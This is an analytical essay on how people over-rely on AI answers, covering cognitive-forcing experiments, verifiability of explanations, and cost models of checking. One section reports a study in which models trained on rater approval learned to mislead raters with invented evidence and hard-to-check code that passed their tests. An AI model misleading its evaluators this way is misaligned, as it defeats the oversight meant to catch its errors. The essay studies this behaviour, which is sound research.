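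The trial also found no detectable increase in the checklist group's overall time. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through the checklist. Yet in separate interviews, doctors who used the same checklist while thinking aloud responded well to it, and many went back and reconsidered the problem. A required step can therefore seem useful without improving accuracy, and people may complete it without thinking.

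### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to reduce the carbohydrate in each meal by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants made both choices from lists of about ten ingredients. If they guessed at random, they would pick the right ingredient to replace about 10% of the time and the best complete swap about 1% of the time.

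The simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the others it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next most, which contained little. Each suggestion came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour would be. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could catch the error, because the overlooked ingredient, such as rice, would be missing from the list.

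Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, as explainable AI systems usually do. One of these also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. Three forcing designs held the suggestion and explanation back:

- **Answer on request:** participants saw them only if they clicked a button.
- **Judgment first:** participants made both choices alone before seeing the AI's suggestion.
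- **Wait:** participants spent 30 seconds with a message that the AI was processing the image.

The researchers expected people who had asked for a suggestion to take more interest in it, and people who had already answered to be curious about why the AI's answer differed from theirs. They expected people to form a guess during the wait, which they could then compare with the explanation. In a sixth condition, participants worked without AI.

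The researchers recruited 260 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 199. They dropped 49 people who, in more than 55% of questions, had tried to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate, and 12 who had seen only designs that the paper does not report. Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, each with a different design. The first meal in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12.

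| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best complete swap | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Copied the AI's complete swap | – | 30% | 26% |
| **All meals** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best complete swap | 17% | 35% | 33% |

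The drop from 49% to 8% is the best evidence that people accept suggestions by default. Both figures come from the same meals, so a lack of knowledge about food can't explain the difference. People who could have found the right ingredient alone often stopped looking once they had a suggestion, even though the explanation contained enough information to reveal the error. But every AI design included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations made people more accepting or whether a suggestion alone would have had the same effect.

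Forcing recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy. It cut overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. On the complete swap, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The complete swap is a poor measure of overreliance, however, because someone who accepted the AI's wrong ingredient and then picked a different replacement counted as making an independent error. With ordinary explanations, this happened in about a third of the decisions where the AI was wrong.

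### Why overall accuracy did not improve

The researchers predicted that forcing would improve performance across all meals, but it did not. People made the best complete swap on 35% of meals with ordinary explanations and 33% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The reason is that forcing also made people reject more of the AI's right suggestions, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out. The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of how many. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so those meals count for a quarter of overall accuracy. With ordinary explanations, people found the right ingredient on 56% of all meals and on 8% of those the AI got wrong, so they must have found it on about 72% of those the AI got right. The same calculation gives 67% for forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lowered it by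 about five points on the rest, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

These estimates also suggest that forcing made people more selective about which of the AI's suggestions they accepted. If it had simply led some people to ignore the AI and work alone, nearly half would have had to do so to raise accuracy on the AI's errors from 8% to 27%. Accuracy on the meals that the AI got right would then have fallen to about 57%, because people without an AI found the right ingredient on only about 40% of those meals. It fell only to about 67%. People under forcing may have read the explanations more closely, or they may have kept their own answer when they felt sure and deferred to the AI otherwise.

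Even with forcing, people found the right ingredient far less often than the AI did. A person working with the AI can score below it only by rejecting right suggestions, so overreliance can't explain the gap, although Buçinca and colleagues partly attribute it to remaining overreliance. With ordinary explanations, people failed to choose the right ingredient on about 28% of the meals the AI got right, and with forcing, on about 33%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 75%, compared with 42% for people working alone.

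That much rejection is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept whatever an AI suggests. Some of the rejections may have been careless, since the researchers kept participants who had picked an ingredient that was not on the plate in up to half the questions. If so, people may also have accepted some wrong suggestions out of carelessness.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only where it is likely to improve the final decision, based on the AI's uncertainty and the person's motivation to think. If the AI were reliably less certain when it was wrong, this would avoid much of the loss on correct suggestions. But an error the AI was confident about would not trigger forcing, so people could accept it without being made to think first.

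Their results also matter for how researchers evaluate explanations. Some studies ask participants to predict an AI's output from its explanation instead of making a decision with the AI's help. Buçinca and colleagues argue that this task acts as a strong form of cognitive forcing because it makes people study the explanation, so these studies may exaggerate how much explanations help people make decisions.

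### How much of a burden forcing was

After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One row has no figure for people who worked without an AI because the statement was about trusting the AI.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
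| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Forcing and ordinary explanations differed significantly only in complexity. People found forcing no more difficult, and the small declines in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. People clearly preferred either kind of help to none.

The paper's abstract states that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This claim rests on the negative correlation the researchers had predicted between how acceptable people found a design and how well they performed when the AI was wrong. People who performed better in those cases tended to trust the system less and to want it less, and those who found more of the right ingredients tended to rate the task as more difficult. But these correlations don't show that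 forcing people to think made them dislike the system, because a person who notices an AI making mistakes has a good reason to trust it less, whatever the interface. The individual designs within each group also did not differ significantly in performance or ratings, so the data don't support a ranking in which each more effective design is less liked.

Later work sometimes states the trade-off more strongly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often perceived the most effective interventions as "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". Buçinca and colleagues asked about only one of these three, complexity.

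The ratings may also understate the burden. In the wait design, a 30-second wait for each of 13 meals adds six and a half minutes to a block, in a study that took 15 minutes on average. People can find a task easy and still object to how long it takes, especially if they face the same delay every day at work.

### People who enjoy thinking and people who don't

If people accept answers to avoid mental effort, the effect of forcing them to think might depend on how much they enjoy that effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured this enjoyment with four items from the Need for Cognition questionnaire and split participants at the median score. In the table below, an asterisk marks a significant difference from ordinary explanations within the same half of participants.

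| | High scorers, ordinary | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, ordinary | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29%* | 9% | 26%* |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57%* | 50% | 37% |
| Made the best complete swap | 2% | 11%* | 3% | 6% |
| **All meals** | | | | |
| Made the best complete swap | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |

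The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already enjoy thinking, and so could widen the gap between them and others. The evidence comes mostly from the complete swap, on which only people who scored high on Need for Cognition improved significantly when the AI was wrong. Both halves improved significantly at finding the right ingredient, and by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). Even on the complete swap, a significant result in only one half does not show that the halves differ. Showing that would require a direct test of whether the effect of forcing depends on Need for Cognition, and the paper reports only separate tests for each half.

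High scorers also chose the AI's wrong ingredient more often than low scorers. With ordinary explanations, they did so 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers. This fits poorly with the view that overreliance comes from a reluctance to think. But low scorers did not find the right ingredient more often. They made more errors of their own, which suggests that some were neither following the AI nor solving the problem.

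Unexpectedly, high scorers trusted the AI less with forcing than with ordinary explanations (3.56 against 3.89) and were less keen to use the system (3.44 against 3.75). Low scorers showed no significant difference on any rating, and their average trust was 3.93 in both cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy thinking less might benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it. The data give some reason to expect acceptance, but the researchers did not test a stricter design.

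### Does forcing prompt thought or make relying more expensive?

If people accept AI answers by default, forcing them to think first works by interrupting that default. On the cost-benefit view, forcing instead works by making the AI's answer take more effort to use, but Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also suggest that forcing people to think first makes the task more difficult, but this fits the evidence poorly. Harder mazes increased overreliance in their studies, and participants in the meal experiment did not rate the task as more difficult with forcing.

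The cost explanation adds one term to the earlier condition for engaging: *r*, the cost of relying on the AI. Engaging is now worthwhile when

(*q* − *a*) × *B* > *c* − *r*.

A forcing step that raises *r* can make engaging worthwhile even if checking is no easier and the reward is no larger, and a larger increase should have a larger effect. At the meal experiment's pay of about $10 an hour, a 30-second wait costs a worker about eight cents, while a one-second click costs less than a third of a cent. If people can avoid the wait by answering alone, the wait should reduce overreliance much more than the click does. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, which is some evidence against the cost explanation. But only about 44 people saw each design, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

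A better experiment would make relying on the AI take more effort, without prompting any thought. For instance, people who accepted the AI's answer might have to copy out a long code afterwards. If effort is what matters, overreliance should fall once they learn about this extra work. If people need an interruption that makes them think about the question, overreliance should fall much less.

Another experiment could make everyone wait 30 seconds but have half of the participants remember a string of digits during the wait, leaving them little attention for the photograph. If forcing works by giving people a chance to deliberate, it should help the distracted half much less. If it works by making the AI's answer slow to obtain, both halves should benefit about equally. A simpler version would show the photograph to only half of the participants during the wait.

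Rewards could also help to separate the two explanations. If people accept answers purely by default, money should make little difference, yet larger bonuses reduced overreliance in the maze studies even though nothing forced people to think first. The meal experiment gave people little financial reason to be right. Everyone received $2.50, and only the best performer in each of three recruitment batches earned a further $3. Repeating the experiment with a payment for each right answer would show how much of the 64% overreliance remains.

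## The view that most AI answers have no cheap check

Making people stop and think helps only if they can find the error by thinking. In the meal experiment, they could, because the photograph showed the ingredient that the AI had missed. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most tasks offer no easy way to do that, whatever the AI shows.

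Fok and Weld concede that the first half of this may look self-evident. But most designers of explainable AI were aiming for an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld think such accuracy matters little for a single decision. People often solve a problem by intuition and build an argument for the answer afterwards. The argument misdescribes how they got there, but a listener can still use it to check the answer. A printout of every weight in a large model is perfectly accurate, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

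### What makes an answer checkable

Anyone can check an AI's solution to a maze by following the path it drew, or its answer about Einstein's birthplace by reading the sentence it quoted. A judge can't do the same when a tool predicts that a defendant will reoffend. The tool may list the features that counted most, such as age and earlier convictions, but confirming that these are correct doesn't tell the judge whether the defendant will reoffend. The outcome lies in the future and depends partly on things the judge can't observe and the tool can't measure.

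The format of an explanation doesn't determine whether it helps a reader check the answer. Fok and Weld compare the Einstein sentence with a film review that an AI has wrongly labelled as positive. The AI highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme, but the review goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. To catch the error, a reader has to read and judge the whole review, which was the original task. An AI can also give a right answer with a bad explanation, and a reader who rejects the answer for that reason is worse off for having checked.

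Most cases fall between the maze and the courtroom. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90% of the route would still save enough effort to be useful. Some checks can confirm only one answer. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. A small change to the question can also remove the check. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one of them shows only that it is reachable. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would restore the check, but the reader would still have to trust that each path is the shortest, because comparing the three can't reveal a shorter route that the AI missed.

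The idea has a precedent in research on groups. Fok and Weld cite work from 1986 in which groups solving mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it to the rest. This works only if the others know enough to recognise a correct solution, and people who ask an AI about law or surgery often lack that knowledge.

### Twenty-nine results

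To support the thesis, Fok and Weld collected 29 results from experiments on AI explanations. They marked whether each explanation enabled verification and whether it led to complementary performance. The explanation enabled verification in five results, and all five clearly showed complementary performance. Three others also showed it, but people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence achieved it too, so the explanation may have added nothing. The remaining 21 showed no complementary performance.

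| Explanation | Results | Marked as enabling verification | Clear complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features behind the prediction, listed or highlighted | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons in words | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Marked-up or similar images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Path through a maze | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five marks placed at random across 29 rows would have had about a one in 119,000 chance of landing on exactly the right five. Some results come from the same paper, so they aren't fully independent, but coincidence is still a poor explanation. A more serious possibility is that the outcomes influenced the marks. Fok and Weld knew how each experiment had come out, and they don't describe a scoring rule or a second rater who hadn't seen the results.

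Almost anyone would agree on whether an explanation enables verification for a maze or a recidivism prediction, but marking the seven results with reasons in words requires judgment. Two of these experiments, by Parrish and colleagues and by Bowman and colleagues, asked multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld marked only Bowman's as enabling verification, and only Bowman's succeeded. People could question the AI in that experiment, which may justify the distinction. But Fok and Weld don't give this reason, and elsewhere in the paper they warn that interactive explanations can reinforce biases. They also didn't mark the experiment by Bansal and colleagues as enabling verification, although it used law-school test questions, and a careful reader can work out whether an argument about such a question holds.

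Complementary performance is also weak evidence that people verified the AI's answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues, who had also asked general-knowledge questions. On those questions, people who answered correctly had sent the AI fewer messages than people who answered wrongly, an average of 4.5 against 5.6. This would make sense if people answered what they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest, a strategy that can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone without any checking. The evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The reanalysis found no such pattern on the long-text questions, the ones Fok and Weld appear to count.

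Two other accounts fit the table about as well. Eighteen of the 24 unmarked results used feature-based explanations, which may be a weak kind. It may also matter whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Recchia and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, and outperformed both when the person was better. Fok and Weld acknowledge that in some of the studies they review, the AI was so far ahead that any explanation was unlikely to produce complementary performance.

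The 29 results also do not represent what people ask an AI. Eight of them concern income, recidivism, pretrial detention or lending. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date or a spreadsheet formula can often look up the date or try the formula. The table therefore supports a claim about the tasks researchers had studied by 2023, but it does not show how many everyday AI answers are as hard to check.

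### Harder mazes and harder biographies

A later paper, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), varied how hard the decision was and found nearly the opposite of the maze studies. Its 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI gave its answer above the text. For about half the participants, it also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against that answer.

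The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *s* is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty score is

*d* = 1 − (*s* − 0.2) / 0.8.

The score is 0 when everyone chooses the same profession, 0.5 when 60% do, and 1 when people spread evenly over all five. The 14 biographies the AI got wrong scored between 0.1 and 0.66. Each participant saw five of them with the AI's answer, mixed with 14 that the AI got right.

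On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than people without them. Both groups accepted more wrong answers as difficulty rose, but the increase was steeper with highlights, so the benefit disappeared. If the researchers entered the difficulty score into their model unchanged, the coefficients imply that highlights cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by more than half at a score of 0.1 and made no difference at about 0.5.

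This pattern is less secure than the paper's title suggests. The effect's dependence on difficulty was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.039). When Zhang and colleagues sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared both groups with people's answers without AI, the two groups did not differ significantly at any level. They had also expected highlights to make no difference on easy decisions, so the verification explanation came after the result.

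In the maze studies, by contrast, a highlighted path helped most on the hardest mazes. The two findings can both be true because "hard" meant something different in each. A bigger maze takes much longer to solve, but a reader can still check a highlighted path without knowing which exit is right.

A biography is harder to classify when two professions are plausible, though it takes no longer to read. Suppose the person is a surgeon, but the AI answers "physician" and highlights "patients" and "hospital". A reader who already recognizes that the person is a surgeon can see why the AI went wrong. For a reader who is unsure, the highlights give a reason for the AI's answer but no way to test it, because both words fit either profession.

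Mazes and biographies affect different terms in the earlier condition for engaging, (*q* − *a*) × *B* > *c*. A bigger maze raises *c*, the effort of engaging, and the path lowers it again. Throughout, *q*, the accuracy a person can reach by engaging, stays close to 100%. A harder biography lowers *q*, and highlights do little to raise it. The AI was right on about 74% of the biographies overall. If it did equally well on the close ones, a reader who could reach only 65% on them would lose accuracy by engaging, however large the reward.

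This reconciliation doesn't explain why people accepted some wrong answers even on the easiest biographies, a result that surprised the researchers. A reader who knows the answer shouldn't need highlights to reject a wrong one. Perhaps the highlights helped by drawing people back to the text, which would be closer to cognitive forcing than to verification.

The two experiments also differed in task and in type of explanation, so a proper test would change only what the reader has to know. For example, participants could see the same nearest-exit mazes with the same highlighted path and be asked either which exit is open or which is nearest. The path should help much more with the first question than with the second.

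### Expert answers in the hands of non-experts

Many people ask an AI because they don't know the subject. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking tests with an AI assistant, found that experts used the assistant mainly as a sanity check and were more likely to notice and ignore information it had made up, which less expert users often missed. An answer that one reader can check easily can therefore be very hard for another to check.

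Recchia and colleagues measured how well non-experts can judge an AI's answers when they have time and a search engine. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each option, read an answer and argument from GPT-4 (a version from June 2023), and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without any AI tools before making a final estimate. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

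Final accuracy was 74% for people who saw only the answer and 73% for those who also had the list. Copying GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Each participant spent roughly 16 hours on research, at $17.50 a question, and on average they were no more accurate than if they had copied.

A separate group of ten people answered the questions with web search alone and also averaged 73%. This is one of the few recent comparisons between checking a supplied answer and working without one, but the group was very small and the researchers did not randomly assign people to it. Scores within the group varied widely, with two people doing better than all 106 who had seen the AI's answers and two doing worse than almost all of them.

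Still, the averages suggest that people failed to use much of what they found. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and search alone led to the right answer on 73%. If their errors had been unrelated, at least one of the two would have been right on about 93% of the questions. People who had both could in principle have done much better than 75% if they could tell which to believe when the two disagreed.

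Doing their own research tended to make participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Someone who confirms two true statements in a faulty argument may become more convinced of its conclusion. The same happened with a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers. Participants were still somewhat critical, since they moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

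In a companion study, 192 participants could question an older model, GPT-3.5, but could not consult outside sources. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%.

These results show how poor a long check can be, but the questions were unusually hard to look up. The researchers had rewritten the legal and medical ones so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine. Some questions were also easier to check than others. One asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the two options differed by a single word. A dictionary would probably have done much to settle that question, but there is no comparable entry to look up for a dispute about what a court would admit as evidence.

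### Raters with three minutes

People who rate AI answers for a living often have much less than 20 minutes to check each one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model on the approval of such raters. Their models were small and are now well behind the state of the art, but the study does an unusually good job of separating the difficulty of checking from the willingness to check.

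In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers compared each model before and after training it with rewards that stood in for human approval. For the reading questions, they used one reward modeled on people's judgments of arguments on this kind of question and another modeled on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

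| | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows overreliance as defined earlier. The models barely improved at the tasks themselves, and in the first row, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

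The evaluators kept trying after the models were trained. Readers used the full three minutes before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the answers had become harder to check. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters found hard to follow, so they relied on tests. Its faulty programs sometimes passed every test the raters wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first.

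Wen and colleagues did not vary the three-minute time limit, so they can't tell how much of the damage came from haste. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps a quarter of an hour's reading, so raters could only sample them. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so answers to these questions can be checked, but not in three minutes. In a further test, models trained on whether their answers were correct misled raters far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that training for approval caused the problem.

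### Can better tools supply the check?

An obvious reply to Fok and Weld is that checking can be made easier. Good test software makes a program easier to check, and a factual claim is easier to check when someone has already found the relevant page. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built at Google DeepMind to make factual claims easier to check. Their raters used web research to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The tool split a sentence into separate claims, searched for each, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence.

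The tool was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Individual raters without help were right on 75.1%, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the tool was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the tool for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters the tool's output on the low-confidence sentences. Showing them its search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. The totals imply that raters with this help judged about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly. This is complementary performance on a realistic task, even though the AI did worse on those sentences than the raters did alone.

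Also showing raters the tool's explanation, verdict and confidence was less useful, because they then relied on the tool too much. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had found the same over-reliance with ChatGPT's explanations, and *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found it again when people checked answers about long documents. These results support Fok and Weld's first claim, that an explanation should help the reader verify the answer, but weaken their second. How easily a reader can check a factual sentence depends partly on what tools have been built for checking it.

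The benefit may not last. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards a verdict made them worse at rating. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers would have to keep adapting the help to its users.

The arrangement also leaves many errors uncaught. By the published figures, the tool was wrong on about 236 sentences, and no person checked roughly 125 of those because the tool's confidence was high enough to skip review. The tool also depends on retrieving relevant information. A search can find a person's birthplace, for example, but there is not yet any record of whether a particular defendant will reoffend.

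## The view that leaving an answer unchecked is often reasonable

Google DeepMind's fact-checking tool skipped human review when its confidence was high, and handing those sentences to people would have lowered accuracy. By the published figures, the tool was right on about 92% of them, compared with about 82% for a majority vote of unaided raters. People who check very little may also be acting sensibly, because most of the answers they receive are right, checking takes time, and a check sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

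### When a check pays

A simple rule illustrates the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds and fixes the error, *L* the loss from a wrong answer, *c* the cost of the check, and *f* the chance that a check overturns a right answer. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check plus the average loss from right answers that it spoils. This is the earlier condition for engaging, (*q* − *a*) × *B* > *c*, with the gain in accuracy split into its parts. In the maze studies the condition described what people do, but here it describes what they would do if they wanted to lose as little as possible.

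Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, 5% of answers are wrong, and a check corrects 60% of the wrong answers but also changes 1% of the right answers to wrong ones. A check then prevents $3.00 of losses on average. If it takes six minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour, it costs $3.00 in time and an average of $0.95 in right answers made wrong. The total of $3.95 is more than the check saves, so it isn't worth doing. A one-minute check that works equally well costs $1.45 and is worth doing, as is any such check that takes less than about four minutes.

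Checking can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If fewer than about 1.6% of the answers were wrong, even an instant check would introduce more errors than it fixed. Checking isn't always worthwhile when errors are common, either. GPT-4 was often wrong in Recchia and colleagues' study, but people who did long research did no better than if they had copied its answers, so the effort would not have been justified however much was at stake.

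People can do better than checking everything or nothing if they have some idea which answers are doubtful. In the table below, a user receives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and each check takes six minutes. The user has doubts about 20 answers, including four of the wrong ones. The last column assumes that the user accepts every wrong answer that a check doesn't fix.

| | Time spent | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net gain | Overreliance |
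|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 hours | 0 | 0 | $0 | 100% |
| Check all 100 | 10 hours | 3.0 | 0.95 | −$95 | 40% |
| Check the 20 doubtful ones | 2 hours | 2.4 | 0.16 | $164 | 52% |

The most profitable policy leaves 80% of answers unchecked and has a higher overreliance rate than checking everything. But the profit depends on how well the user's doubts identify wrong answers, and a well-written wrong answer may not raise any doubt. If the doubts were no better than chance, the same 20 checks would lose $19.

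### Grading the choice or the result

Skipping a check may have been a good choice even when the answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld separate two standards that researchers often conflate under the name "appropriate reliance". Reliance is appropriate under the outcome-graded standard when a person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. It is appropriate under the strategy-graded standard when the person accepts the AI's answer if the AI can be expected to outperform them, and rejects it otherwise.

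Fok and Weld have two objections to grading reliance on AI by its outcome. First, nobody can grade a decision until its outcome is known, and a patient who went to the best doctor in the world did not choose badly just because the treatment failed. Second, identical decisions can get different grades. Two loan applications may contain the same information and receive the same AI prediction, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, a loan officer who followed the AI both times would have relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, despite having no way to tell the cases apart.

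In their most extreme example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, the person should clearly accept the AI's answer. Grading by outcome would still count this as overreliance the one time in 100,000 that the AI is wrong.

Most of the experiments described so far grade by outcome, and some of their results look different by the other standard. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI was so much more accurate than people working alone that, judging by average accuracy, participants should have accepted every suggestion.

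However, participants had more information than the averages. Fok and Weld list several kinds of information that people can base an expectation on. Someone who knows only the AI's past performance can do no better than defer to it every time, which rules out complementary performance. The details of the case can also help. Experienced photographers, for example, leave the camera's automatic exposure on most of the time but override it in snow, where it tends to fail. The AI's answer can be informative too. If a cautious AI almost never raises a false alarm, a user can accept its alarms and examine only the cases it passes. In the meal experiment, participants could also have used the AI's list of ingredients to spot its errors. Whether they relied appropriately therefore depends on how much of this information they should have used, which the strategy-graded standard doesn't specify.

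The standard also depends only on who is more likely to be right, not on the size of the loss or the effort of finding out. By this definition, a person who is slightly more accurate than the AI should reject its answer even if redoing the work takes an hour and almost nothing depends on the result. The rule for when a check is worthwhile handles such cases better. Fok and Weld also acknowledge that people who misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's may lower the team's performance by following the strategy.

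Researchers who study how people monitor machines have had a similar dispute about the word "complacency", which accident investigators often apply to an operator who missed a fault. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection from 2000 that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design." An operator with ten instruments, for example, can't watch them all at once, and should look least often at the ones that seldom fail. Even on the best schedule, some faults will occur between looks. A missed fault is evidence of complacency only if the operator looked less often than that schedule required.

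The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. A sensible operator would check the automation less often in those conditions, because each check takes time from another task. But the finding doesn't show that operators under such pressure check as often as they should.

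### Whose loss counts

A decision not to check can be reasonable for the person who makes it but bad for someone else. Suppose a rater who labels AI answers loses $0.10 for each wrong label, and the other figures are the same as before. A check saves the rater about a fifth of a cent. At $30 an hour, that covers a quarter of a second of work, or about a third of a second if the rater never overturns a right answer, which is too short to read an answer. If the developer who trains a model on the label loses $100 when it is wrong, the developer would want the rater to spend up to four minutes checking. Even a one-minute check would be worthwhile for the rater only if the penalty for a wrong label rose to about $24, which is probably far more than the rater earns from the label.

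Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a formal model of this gap between workers and the institutions that employ them. A worker in the model decides whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task alone, with the usual chance of success. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns.

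Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the worker's accuracy when working alone, *V* the value to the worker of a right result over a wrong one, *H* the cost of doing the task by hand, *s* the share of the AI's errors that the check catches, and *k* the cost of checking. The worker's gain from checking is

(1 − *a*) × (*V* × *w* − *H*) × *s* − *k*.

The worker chooses the amount of checking that maximizes this, and doesn't check at all if no amount makes it positive. The model somewhat overstates the value of checking because it leaves out the chance that a check turns a right answer into a wrong one.

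In an example Huang and colleagues use to illustrate the model, a decision that is good for the worker can hurt the institution. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A right result rather than a wrong one is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30% of the worker's effort. If the task takes a worker 2.5 units of effort by hand, delegating it without checking saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 units from the extra errors and so comes out 1.1 units ahead. The institution loses 2.6 units from those errors and saves only 0.75 in effort, so it ends up 1.85 units worse off.

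Whether this worker checks depends on how good they are at it. With these figures, a worker whose most thorough check would catch less than about 26% of the AI's errors gains nothing by checking, so doesn't check. A worker whose most thorough check would catch half of the errors puts in about two-thirds of the maximum effort and catches 40% of them. That raises the success rate to just under 76%, which is slightly better than the worker does alone, and the institution also gains. The same AI therefore makes one worker more valuable and another less valuable, even though neither has misjudged anything.

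The model also predicts that behaviour can change abruptly. The benefit of delegating changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is either all or none, and a small change in ability can make the worker switch between them. This abruptness depends partly on the model's assumptions. When Huang and colleagues gave each additional bit of delegation a larger penalty than the last, some workers delegated only part of their work and the change became gradual.

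A more accurate AI can lower the success rate. For example, suppose a faster worker needs only one unit of effort to do the task by hand and can't catch the AI's errors. If the AI is right 65% of the time, this worker is better off doing the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, the worker is better off delegating, and the success rate drops to 70%. Institutions could respond by rewarding workers for checking, which in the model leads more of them to check what they delegate. But this works only if the institution can observe the effort.

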